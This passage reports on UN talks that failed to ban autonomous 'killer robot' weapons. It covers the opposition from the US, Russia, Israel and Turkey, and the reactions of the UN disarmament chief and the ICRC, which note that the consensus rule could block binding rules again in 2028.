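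According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and Russia's procedural objections forced several meetings to be cancelled. Russia had told delegates in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that human control was important, and that each state should choose its own form of control. That would let a government decide whether its own commander had exercised enough control over the drone that hit the water truck. Turkey had also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

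The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and still wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. But the convention works by consensus, so any state that opposed binding rules in November can block them again in 2028.
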